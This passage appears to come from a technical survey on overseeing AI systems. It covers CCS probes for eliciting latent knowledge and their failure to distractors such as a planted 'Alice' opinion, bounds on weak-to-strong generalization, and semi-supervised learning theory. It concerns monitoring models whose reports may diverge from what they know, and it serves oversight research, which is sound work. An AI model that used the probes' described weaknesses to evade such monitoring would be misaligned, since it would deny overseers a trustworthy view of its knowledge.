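loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second part, the confidence term, penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

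To answer the question, Burns, Ye and colleagues averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which means "yes". But the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes", so they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards particular answers, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS was measuring something other than the answer the model was about to give. The misleading prompts had little effect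 on most of the other models, so those models provided little additional evidence.

### What the loss permits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can be consistent in this way. The case for CCS had rested on the idea that few features other than truth are consistent like this.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a proof has an even number of pages. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

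- consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence term: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- averaged answer: [h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe answers "yes" to exactly the proofs with an even number of pages.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe, including an imperfect one. Take the pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and replace each probability with 1 minus itself, giving 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is still 0.01, but the answer has changed from "yes" to "no". Doing this for any chosen set of questions can produce any pattern of answers at the same loss. (For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues corrected the confidence term, which had rewarded probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. With the correction, the term is 0.01 both before and after the change.)

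### Banana, shed and Alice

To find out what probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. They also tried two simpler methods that ignore consistency: k-means, which divides the points into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which here divides them along the direction in which they vary most. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

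The task was to tell whether a film review was positive, and the crudest distraction was a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", added to the end of each text. All three methods did well on ordinary prompts, but with the random words their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the random word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

This result is surprising because both statements in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give p⁺ and p⁻ the same value and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to the combination of label and final word. For example, it could give a high value to "positive" followed by "Banana" and "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low value to the other two combinations. A probe for the review's sentiment likewise has to respond to the combination of review and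 label. Chinchilla evidently represented both combinations in a way a linear probe could read, and the meaningless combination of label and final word was more salient.

The next distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and the researchers chose at random whether it said she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough with Chinchilla, while a model trained to follow instructions needed several. Farquhar and colleagues point out, though, that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion was the same as the label at the end, without representing an opinion at all.

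A third experiment ruled out that explanation by leaving Alice's opinion on the final example unstated. The task was to pick the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer about companies, and in its worked examples she answered correctly on every other topic. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on the other topics. The probes differed only in their starting values, so chance decided which answer each one learned. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, but a plot of the representations showed four distinct clusters, which a method could have divided by either the correct answer or Alice's.

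This third experiment comes closest to the human simulator, but the wording of its prompt weakens it. The statements that the probe had to classify ended with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and according to the prompt, Alice would again avoid saying "Company". Within that story, it is *true* that Alice picks the wrong topic, so a probe that followed Alice was arguably tracking the truth about what she says. The researchers scored it on the topic of the text instead.

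Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the consistency term contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the underlying problem to CCS's implicit assumption that knowledge is the second most salient difference between the paired statements, after the "Yes" or "No" at the end, which normalization removes.

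### How much of this the sceptics concede

Defenders of CCS can reply that the theorem describes strange probes that the loss permits but training may seldom find. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show that training finds such probes, or even that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe with more coordinates than training examples can fit almost any pattern of answers to those examples, but it will be right about new ones only if the pattern follows a direction in the representation. Few properties as arbitrary as having an even number of pages are likely to follow such a direction.

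The theorem refutes the argument that consistency alone identifies truth. Which features are salient remains an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. CCS classified film reviews well when they contained no added distraction. On the topic task, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer when the texts ended in random words.

Farquhar and colleagues also accept that nobody would expect to find "Banana" and "Shed" in real data, and that better methods should avoid such trivial distractions. They expect opinions to be harder to exclude, because one person's beliefs about a statement and its negation are usually consistent too. (Anthropic's 2026 stress tests examine newer methods for this weakness.) Their evidence for this is weaker, because when they looked for probes that had picked up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, they found mostly inconsistent and inaccurate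 ones. They still thought their hypothesis was probably right.

They reject Burns's reply that a model has only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. They argue that models can represent a great many features, and that the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all be useful for predicting internet text. Neither side has counted these features. The experiments show that one planted rival feature can win, but they don't show that a model contains hundreds of natural ones.

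A well-chosen prompt can make the intended feature stand out more. On questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made all three methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a problem, since the instruction should not change what the model knows and they could tell which prompt was better only because they had the correct answers.

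Labels are a more promising way to exclude rivals. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, including those where the unsupervised methods followed Alice or the random words, so the correct answer was still in the representation. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but they point out that accurate labels are hard to get for a model that knows more than people do. They leave open whether it is harder to get such labels or to make unsupervised methods work.

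The number of correct labels needed also depends on which questions they cover. In the anti-capitalist experiment, only labels on texts about companies could distinguish the truth from Alice's answers, because the two agreed on texts about animals and albums.

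## The view that correction depends on where the errors fall

Learning theorists ask where the overseer's mistakes fall among the cases that the student treats as alike, whereas defenders and critics of the pointing view disagree about which concept the student will pick up. The theorists expect training to correct a mistake if the student groups it with many correctly labelled cases, and to preserve it if the whole group is mislabelled.

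### Ten clusters and 300 mistakes

Suppose a student's representation sorts 1,000 answers into ten clusters of 100, and all the answers in a cluster have the same true label, "correct" or "incorrect". The cluster assumption then holds perfectly. The overseer labels 300 of the answers wrongly, and a simple program relabels every answer with the majority label of its cluster. The outcome depends entirely on how the 300 mistakes are spread:

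| Overseer's wrong labels | Labels the vote changes | Wrong labels after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in every cluster | 300 | 0 (0%) |
| 100 in each of three clusters, none elsewhere | 0 | 300 (30%) |
| 51 in each of five clusters, 9 in each of the other five | 290 | 500 (50%) |
| 49 in each of five clusters, 11 in each of the other five | 300 | 0 (0%) |

Moving ten mistakes, from the 51–9 split to the 49–11 split, reduces the final error from 50% to zero. With the 51–9 split, the vote fixes 45 wrong labels and makes 245 right ones wrong. An overseer who saw only that the program had changed 290 labels could not distinguish this result from the cases in which it changed 300 and got everything right.

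Training has the same difficulty. With the 51–9 split, a student that gave every true label would disagree with the overseer 300 times, while one that followed the majority in each cluster would disagree 290 times. If training selects the student that disagrees least with the overseer, from those that give one answer per cluster, it selects the one that gets about half of the answers wrong.

Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a cluster. If the overseer had a 30% chance of being wrong on each case, independently of the others, the probability of 51 or more mistakes in a cluster of 100 would be about one in 100,000. Concentrated errors therefore suggest a common cause.

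### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

Real representations seldom have such clean clusters, and students don't take votes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) replaced clusters with neighbourhoods and proved an upper bound on the error of a student that learns from weak labels. Earlier theory on learning from crude labelling rules left out the student's representation, so its guarantees were weak. One such result guarantees only that a student learning from a rule that is wrong 11% of the time will be wrong on at most 39% of the cases the rule labels.

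The *neighbourhood* of a case is the set of cases that count as similar to it. It could be every point within a fixed distance of the case in the representation or, for a piece of text, all of its fluent paraphrases. The theorem applies to any definition under which, if case A is a neighbour of case B, then B is also a neighbour of A.

A student is *robust* at a case if it gives that case and all its neighbours the same answer. Lang and colleagues also prove a less strict version, in which the student may answer a small share of the neighbours differently.

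Expansion measures how thoroughly the overseer's correct labels and mistakes are mixed together. It is defined among cases with the same true label, such as all the unsound proofs. The expansion is at least c if, whichever correctly labelled cases are chosen, the share of all wrongly labelled cases that neighbour them is more than c times the share of all correctly labelled cases chosen. If there are 700 correct labels and 300 wrong ones, and c is 0.8, any 350 of the correctly labelled cases (half) must have more than 120 of the wrongly labelled cases (40%) among their neighbours.

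Two qualifications make the requirement easier to meet. Sets smaller than a chosen share q don't have to expand, and neither do sets that no student could produce, because the theorem uses only sets of correctly labelled cases on which some possible student is both right and robust. Expansion therefore depends on the student as well as the data. Earlier theories of self-training, such as the one in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), used a similar assumption. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to cases that contain both easy and hard patterns.

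The theorem can apply even when the overseer's mistakes are systematic. The mathematician may accept the same kind of broken proof every time, as long as enough of those proofs have correctly marked neighbours. But the overseer must be right on more than half of the cases with each true label. If researchers divide the cases more finely, for example by treating each cluster as a separate group, the overseer's errors must also be scattered.

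Defining a neighbourhood involves a trade-off between expansion and robustness. Expansion is highest if all cases with the same true label are neighbours, but a student is then robust only if it gives them all the same answer. If each case's only neighbour is itself, every student is robust but expansion is zero. The theorem is informative only when, under some definition between these extremes, the mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours and the student gives neighbours the same answer.

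### Why a student can't copy only the mistakes

Suppose the mathematician correctly marks a clumsy proof unsound, and the student agrees and is robust there. A neighbouring proof has the same gap but better prose, and the mathematician marks it sound. Because the student is robust, it gives both proofs the same answer, so it calls the polished one unsound and corrects the mathematician. To copy the mistake, the student would have to get the clumsy proof wrong too or treat the two proofs differently.

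The rest of the proof counts how often this happens. For cases with one true label, let:

- a be the overseer's error rate
- d be the share of cases on which the student disagrees with the overseer
- r be the share of the overseer's mistakes that the student gets right
- e be the student's own error rate

If there are only two possible answers, these numbers are related exactly:

e = d + a − 2ar

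Suppose the overseer gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong. The student corrects 200 of those mistakes but gets 50 of the other 700 cases wrong. It disagrees with the overseer on 250 cases, so e = 0.25 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × (2/3) = 0.15. Counting directly gives the same result, 100 uncorrected mistakes plus 50 new ones. (A related theory in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also expresses the student's gain through its disagreement with the supervisor.)

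Expansion guarantees a minimum for r. If the student is robust everywhere and gets a share g of the correctly labelled cases right, it must get at least cg of the wrongly labelled ones right. Its overall accuracy, 1 − e, equals (1 − a)g + ar. Solving this for g and substituting it into r ≥ cg gives:

r ≥ k(1 − e), where k = c / (1 − a + ca)

Putting this minimum into the equation for e and solving gives the bound that Lang and colleagues prove in their appendix. If the student is not robust on a share n of the cases, the numerator has one more term:

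e ≤ [d − a(2k − 1) + 2kan] / (1 − 2ka)

The derivation confirms the adjusted constant k. The bound is low when expansion is high, the student fits the weak labels fairly well, and n is small. The paper's main text gives a simpler and usually looser version, which is e ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c) for a fully robust student. With no expansion, both versions become e ≤ d + a, which holds for any student and any labels.

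The appendix bound gives the exact results of the vote for the ten clusters when all 1,000 answers have the same true label, every answer is a neighbour of all the others in its cluster, and the student gives one answer per cluster, so that n = 0.

- With 30 mistakes in every cluster, any share of the correctly labelled answers that the student can get right has the same share of the mistakes as neighbours. So c = 1, k = 1 and d = 0.3, and the bound is (0.3 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.
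- With three clusters wholly wrong, no correctly labelled answer has a wrongly labelled neighbour. So c = 0, k = 0 and d = 0, and the bound is 0.3.
- With the 51–9 split, the clusters with few mistakes hold 455 of the 700 correct labels but only 45 of the 300 wrong ones. So c = 0.15 / 0.65 = 3/13, which makes k = 0.3. With d = 0.29, the bound is (0.29 + 0.12) / 0.82 = 0.5.

### Students that could copy every label

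A large student may be able to reproduce the overseer's labels exactly. In the published version of their paper, Lang and colleagues prove that expansion fails if any student under consideration can do this. A student that copies every label gives different answers to a correctly labelled case and its wrongly labelled neighbour, so it is not robust at that correctly labelled case. The correctly labelled cases where it is robust therefore have no wrongly labelled neighbours, which makes c zero.

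Strictly, this argument holds only if those cases make up more than the share q. In the ten clusters with 30 mistakes each, there are no such cases, because every correctly labelled answer has wrongly labelled neighbours. Expansion still holds there, but the copying student is not robust anywhere, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In either case, the theorem does not guarantee that a student that has memorised the overseer's labels will correct any mistakes.

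This seems to be the main obstacle to applying the theorem to language models. A model with billions of adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of labels on a few thousand cases if it trains long enough. Lang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by considering only the students that a given training procedure produces, since a short training run or a penalty on extreme settings may keep the model from copying every label. The guarantee then depends on the length of training as well as on the data.

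Experiments and theory both suggest that more training can make the student worse. In the GPT-4 experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often became less accurate as training went on. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models that learned from a smaller teacher's outputs on 8 to 512 billion tokens. The larger student beat its teacher only when data was limited. With enough data, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, presumably because the student could represent everything the teacher did and had seen enough examples to learn it.

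A student need not be larger than its teacher to outperform it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression with a teacher and a student of the same kind, both trained to completion. They proved that the student outperforms the teacher exactly when the number of examples the teacher labels is in an intermediate range. With too few examples, the student has too little to learn from, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise.

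### Cases the overseer left unlabelled

The mathematician may also leave proofs unmarked, perhaps because they are too long or unfamiliar. Lang and colleagues call it *coverage expansion* when a student does well on cases like these, which had no labels in training.

The argument is almost the same. If the student gets an unlabelled case wrong and is robust there, it gives the same wrong answer to that case's correctly labelled neighbours, and so disagrees with the overseer on them. A student that rarely disagrees with the overseer can therefore make only a few such mistakes, as long as sets of unlabelled cases have many correctly labelled neighbours. With expansion c, the student's error on unlabelled cases is at most the larger of d / (c(1 − a)) and q, plus the share of unlabelled cases on which it is not robust.

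This bound can be loose, because it counts all of the student's disagreement as evidence of error. Some of the disagreement is correction. Unlabelled cases that the student gets right also have wrongly labelled neighbours, and a robust student gets those right too. If unlabelled cases expand at the same rate c towards the correct labels and the wrong ones, the limit for a fully robust student becomes:

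error on unlabelled cases ≤ the larger of q and (d − ca) / (c(1 − 2a))

Suppose the overseer is wrong 30% of the time, c is 1 and q is negligible. A student that disagrees with 34% of the labels then has an error of at most 0.04 / 0.4 = 10% on the unlabelled cases. The looser bound gives 0.34 / 0.7, or about 49%.

Perfect expansion occurs in *co-training*, an older setting in which two models see different parts of each case. Imagine that the mathematician judges only a proof's prose and the student sees only its formulas. If the quality of the prose is unrelated to the formulas, both among sound proofs and among unsound ones, the student cannot tell which proofs the mathematician will misjudge. It can learn from the marks only what distinguishes sound formulas from unsound ones. Lang and colleagues show that c is 1 in this setting and that their bounds reduce to the established result for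 co-training. Real mathematicians also read the formulas, and a student that sees the whole proof can learn to respond to the prose.

### An experiment with "incredible" and "horrible"

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with a very crude rule in place of the overseer. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it gives no label, so it labelled only 6% of the reviews.

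The student was a linear classifier that used representations from SentenceBERT, a model that turns texts into points so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier that saw only which words each review contained. Both learned from the same labels:

| Percentage of reviews classified correctly | Rule | Student using words | Student using SentenceBERT |
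|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews with a label | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive reviews with a label | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative reviews without a label | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive reviews without a label | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All test reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The student that used words copied the rule exactly and called every unlabelled review negative, although the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels. With correct labels, a SentenceBERT classifier reached 89.4%, and the SentenceBERT student got most of the way there from weak labels on 6% of the reviews. Both students had the same weak labels, so the difference must come from the representation. The student that used words treats "incredible" as a separate input, which makes the rule's mistakes easy to copy, but SentenceBERT presumably places "an incredible burden" close to "a horrible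 burden".

To test the bound on correction, the researchers measured expansion for negative and positive reviews separately:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error (a) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule (d) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

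The bounds follow from the appendix formula with n set to zero. For negative reviews, k = 0.848 / (0.89 + 0.093) = 0.862, and the bound is (0.12 − 0.080) / (1 − 0.190) = 0.050. For positive reviews, k = 0.497 / (0.67 + 0.164) = 0.596, and the bound is (0.29 − 0.063) / (1 − 0.393) = 0.374. Using k instead of c matters most for the positive reviews, where c would have given a bound of 0.43.

The theory thus predicted correction for negative reviews but did not guarantee it for positive ones, and the student's errors followed the same pattern. If the figures in the table all come from one training run, the equation for e implies that the student still corrected about 41% of the rule's mistakes on positive reviews. These corrections amounted to 13.5% of the labelled positive reviews, but the student mislabelled another 15.5% that the rule had labelled correctly.

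The researchers describe the student's errors as the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the student was on average two points more accurate than the rule, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. The error of 0.04 on negative reviews is harder to explain, because the average accuracy of 95.5% corresponds to an error of 0.045, and the worst run cannot be better than the average. Given the reported spread of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error of about 0.05 or more, which is not clearly within the bound but is still far below the rule's error of 0.11.

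The printed bounds are better read as estimates than as guarantees, because the researchers left out the term for cases on which the student is not robust. A violation of the bounds would therefore not contradict the theorem. If the student were not robust on 10% of the reviews, the bounds would rise to about 0.07 and 0.44. For negative reviews, the bound would stay below the rule's error until that share reached about a quarter.

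For reviews without a label, the researchers reported error bounds of 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, while the errors in the worst run were 0.16 and 0.29. They used a version of the bound that allows different rates of expansion towards correct and wrong labels. The bound for negative reviews is fragile because the measured expansion towards correct labels was only 0.16, and small changes in rounding move the bound by several points. Without the assumption about wrongly labelled neighbours, the bounds would have been about 0.84 and 0.58, which is worse than guessing.

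### Measuring expansion

Expansion is a property of all possible cases, but researchers only have a sample. A sample of reviews rarely contains two that paraphrase each other, so most reviews in it appear to have no neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours. In one of their examples, a negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it positive. A language model first rewrote the review without either of the rule's words, and GPT-4 then rewrote it again to include "horrible". The final version means the same as the original, but the rule labels it correctly.

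For a given student, the estimate of c is a ratio:

(share of wrongly labelled reviews whose generated neighbour the student gets right) / (share of correctly labelled reviews the student gets right)

If the student is right on 72% of the generated neighbours and 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.8. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the ratio in the sample exceeds the true ratio by at most a small amount, simultaneously for all students under consideration. The possible excess shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. More flexible students need larger samples.

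The theorem needs the smallest ratio that any of these students could produce, which is much harder to find. A hundred cases have about 10³⁰ subsets, and checking the expansion of all of them exactly is coNP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient method. A student can produce only some of these sets, but Lang and colleagues still found the search intractable and left open whether a faster method exists. Instead, they trained the student five times, each on a random 80% of the labelled reviews, and took the smallest ratio.

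Five students are unlikely to include the worst one, so testing only five probably overestimates expansion and makes the bounds too optimistic. Generating only one neighbour for each review lowers the estimate, because a wrongly labelled review may have other neighbours that the student gets right.

The check also depended on correct labels at almost every step. The researchers needed them to separate positive from negative reviews, to find the rule's mistakes and to see where the student was right. They also used correct labels to train a classifier that rejected paraphrases that had changed a review's meaning, and it was wrong about 10.6% of the time. They did not use correct labels to decide when to stop training, which would have made the student look better. An overseer with this many correct labels could measure the student's accuracy directly.

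For the same reason, the close match between bounds and errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the student usually gives a review and its paraphrase the same answer, the numerator of the ratio is nearly r, the share of the rule's mistakes that the student gets right. Once r, a and d are known, the equation for e gives the student's error without any theory of expansion. The experiment shows that the student treated paraphrases much alike and that this accounts for its corrections, but not that anyone could have predicted the corrections before training. Lang and colleagues say they intended the procedure as evidence for their assumptions, not as a practical tool.

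The mathematician could still borrow the idea of generated neighbours. A model could rewrite a polished proof in clumsier prose without changing its argument, and the mathematician could mark both versions without knowing they are the same proof. If the marks differ, one must be wrong, and the correctly marked version could help the student. If the mathematician accepts a broken proof in every wording, paraphrases provide no correctly marked neighbour, and a student that treats them all alike has no reason to reject any of them.

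## When does the shape of unlabelled data say anything about the labels?

All three views assume that how a student's representation groups cases carries some information about their true labels. Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of this assumption by asking whether adding m unlabelled examples to n labelled ones reduces the number of labels a learner needs. The answer depends mostly on how the inputs are related to the labels. The theorems don't cover language models or overseers, so applying them to the mathematician's proofs is an inference.

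### Without a link

Suppose that one set of numbers, μ, determines which inputs occur, and another, θ, determines how likely each label is for a given input. For the mathematician, μ could describe how often algebra and geometry proofs turn up, and θ what makes a proof sound. Seeger's argument (2000), which Mey and Loog summarise, assumes that μ and θ are independent before any data arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a pair (μ, θ) after seeing the data is then proportional to:

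[P(μ) × product of P(x | μ) over all inputs] × [P(θ) × product of P(y | x, θ) over labelled inputs]

Unlabelled examples affect only the first bracket, which does not contain θ. So a million unmarked proofs would teach the learner a lot about the mix of subjects but nothing about whether a proof is sound.

Unlabelled data can still help a learner choose among the rules that fit its labels, because a classifier's error rate also depends on which inputs are common (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019, *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*). *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) calculates this benefit for a very simple case, in which every input is a point on a line. Points to the left of an unknown threshold have one label and points to its right have the other. The labelled examples narrow the threshold down to an interval. A learner that knows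 the density of the inputs can split this interval so that half of its probability lies on each side, which halves the worst possible error.

A learner that knows the density can get an error below 1% with 95% confidence from 185 labels, where 300 would be enough without that knowledge. The ratio between the two numbers approaches 2 as the required confidence rises. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that, for small errors, no other use of the density does appreciably better.

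Their proof works by stretching the dense regions of the line and squeezing the sparse ones until the points are evenly spread. This removes the clusters, but a threshold on the original line is still a threshold on the new one. In the worst case, finding a threshold among clustered points is therefore exactly as hard as finding one among evenly spread points.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for any class of rules, the advantage is at most a constant factor that depends only on the class. Later results, which Mey and Loog collect, are more mixed. They depend on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For labels without noise and a finite VC dimension, Darnstädt and colleagues (2013) proved a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, with a factor roughly proportional to the VC dimension. Golovnev and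 colleagues (2019) showed that the factor can really be that large, so a "constant" advantage could mean needing thousands of times fewer labels. (In 2020, Mey and Loog still listed the corresponding question for noisy labels as open.)

If the VC dimension is infinite, the conjecture is false. In an example by Niyogi, all points lie on a closed curve in the plane, and the two halves of the curve have different labels. A learner given the curve only has to find the two points where the label changes. Without the curve, it cannot rule out any labelling of a finite set of points, because some sufficiently winding curve fits each one.

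That example gives the learner the whole curve, which in practice it would have to estimate. Göpfert and colleagues prove that if a class of problems can't be solved with labelled examples alone, adding unlabelled ones doesn't make it solvable, as long as the number of unlabelled examples is a fixed function of the number of labelled ones. Suppose a semi-supervised learner succeeds with n labelled and m unlabelled examples. A supervised learner with n + m labelled examples can then succeed too, because it can discard m of the labels and do the same thing.

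Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so these limits allow a large benefit from a student's representation, but they give no reason to expect one.

The geometric manifold assumption, that the inputs lie close to a surface of few dimensions, does not link the inputs to the labels either. According to Mey and Loog, Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) showed that a supervised learner can adapt to the surface's dimension without knowing where the surface is, and then learns as fast as one that works directly on it. Their result applies to predicting a smoothly varying quantity, a much easier task than Niyogi's. Learning becomes faster only if the quantity is also assumed to vary smoothly in dense regions. Finding that a model's representations of proofs lie near a surface of twenty dimensions would not, on its own, be evidence that unmarked proofs help a learner judge soundness.

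### When labels only have to name the clusters

Castelli and Cover (1995) use the opposite order to Seeger's model. The label is drawn first, and the input is then drawn from a distribution specific to that label, f₁ or f₀. The unlabelled inputs therefore follow a mixture of the two. They assume that the mixture is *identifiable*, meaning that only one pair of components could have produced it, and that the learner has unlimited unlabelled data. Under these assumptions, the learner knows both components exactly and needs labels only to tell which is which.

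This takes very few labels. Let η be the share of cases with label 1, and let the *excess error* be the error above that of the best possible classifier. As Mey and Loog present the result, the excess error after n labels is at most about:

[2√(η(1 − η)) × ∫√(f₁(x) f₀(x)) dx]ⁿ

For two equally common bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, the bracketed term is about 0.61, so ten labels bring the bound below 1%. In ordinary supervised learning, the excess error typically falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

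Castelli and Cover's method requires knowing what kinds of components to look for. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) replaces the components with clusters of any shape. Given a chosen density λ, each connected piece of the region where the inputs are at least that dense is a cluster. Rigollet assumes that the more probable label is the same throughout a cluster, although individual cases may differ. The learner takes a majority vote of the labels in each cluster.

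For cluster j, let δⱼ be the cluster's share of all inputs multiplied by the average gap between the probabilities of the two labels. If the learner knows the clusters, its expected excess error within them is at most:

2 × Σ δⱼ exp(−n δⱼ² / 2)

If there are ten clusters of equal size and 90% of the cases in each have the majority label, then each δⱼ is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. The bound is about 6.5% with 1,000 labels and about 0.3% with 2,000.

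If the labels are an overseer's verdicts, scattered errors mean the vote needs more labels to settle on the right answer. Suppose all cases in a cluster have the same true label and the mathematician is wrong about 30% of them in each of the ten clusters. Then δⱼ falls to 0.04, and it takes 5,000 marks to bring the bound down to 1.5%. If the errors are concentrated, so that the mathematician is wrong about most of the cases in a cluster, the vote there converges exponentially fast to the wrong answer.

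This formula also leaves out the error from estimating the clusters, which in practice the learner has to do from the unlabelled examples. That error falls only as a power of m, so for it to fall as fast as the exponential term, m must grow exponentially with n. The user also has to choose λ. A low value makes the assumption more demanding, because it has to hold over more of the space, and Rigollet warns that using the labels to choose λ would give much worse bounds.

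Unlabelled data do not help outside the clusters, where the learner has to rely on nearby labels. Rigollet suggests that with too few labels it may be better not to classify such cases. The unusual proofs that an overseer may most want help with are the least likely to belong to a cluster. Göpfert and colleagues prove that if labels in even a small region may be arbitrarily close to a coin flip, leaning either way, the worst-case excess error over the whole space falls no faster than 1/√n.

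Ben-David and colleagues argue that even under Rigollet's assumption, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of d, the number of dimensions. This doesn't contradict the exponential rate, because their comparison allows clusters in which the two labels are almost equally common. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, their limit still allows a 4,096-fold reduction. Their supervised learner also divides the space into flat-sided cells, one per cluster, and such cells cannot separate clusters that coil around each other.

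### Gaps that only the larger sample reveals

Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data* (2008), showed that unlabelled points help when the gap between clusters is wider than the typical spacing between unlabelled points but narrower than the spacing between labelled ones. If the clusters are far apart, a handful of labelled points may be enough to reveal them, and the unlabelled points add nothing. If the gap is tiny, neither the labelled nor the unlabelled points reveal the clusters.

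In a cube with sides of length 1, n points in d dimensions are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. The table applies this to 100 labelled and a million unlabelled points, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions | Spacing of labelled points | Spacing of unlabelled points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

In two dimensions, unlabelled data help with gaps from 0.001 to 0.1 wide. In 4,096 dimensions, the useful range is very narrow and includes only gaps nearly as wide as the cube. The faster learning rates that Singh and colleagues derive for predicting a quantity also require far more than n^(2d) unlabelled examples, where n is the number of labels and d is the number of dimensions. With 100 labels and ten dimensions, that means far more than 10⁴⁰ examples.

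These guarantees are for the worst case, and a model's representations do not fill their space evenly. In some models one or two directions hold most of the variance, so the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller than 4,096. But those directions may not be the ones that separate sound proofs from unsound ones.

Epstein and Meir (2019), in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, show how a learned representation can help. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. If the reconstructions are good, the compressed versions of most pairs of inputs must still be some distance apart, since otherwise the network could not reconstruct them as different inputs. The clusters therefore remain separate in fewer dimensions, with somewhat narrower gaps, and this can improve the bound of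 Singh and colleagues. A language model learns to predict text instead of reconstructing it, so the proof does not carry over directly. An autoencoder also has to preserve details irrelevant to the labels, such as the width of a pen stroke in a handwritten 3.

Göpfert and colleagues object that Singh and colleagues mostly compare the learners on problems selected to suit the sample sizes. If the gap between clusters is fixed, a supervised learner will eventually have enough labels to detect the gap too. Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that finite samples are what matter. Their position seems more relevant to an overseer, who has a limited number of labels. When clusters overlap by a fixed amount, however, unlabelled data can improve the learning rate even in the long run, because a supervised learner keeps averaging across the edges of the overlap.

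To avoid their own objection, Göpfert and colleagues constructed a problem with only two possible inputs. The probability that an input has label 1 equals the probability that the input occurs. If one input makes up 60% of cases, it has label 1 in 60% of them, and the other input has label 1 in 40%. A learner can then ignore the labels and give label 1 to whichever input is more common. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the bound on its excess error is about a tenth of what it would be with the labelled examples alone. Göpfert and colleagues call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

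### Three groups on a line

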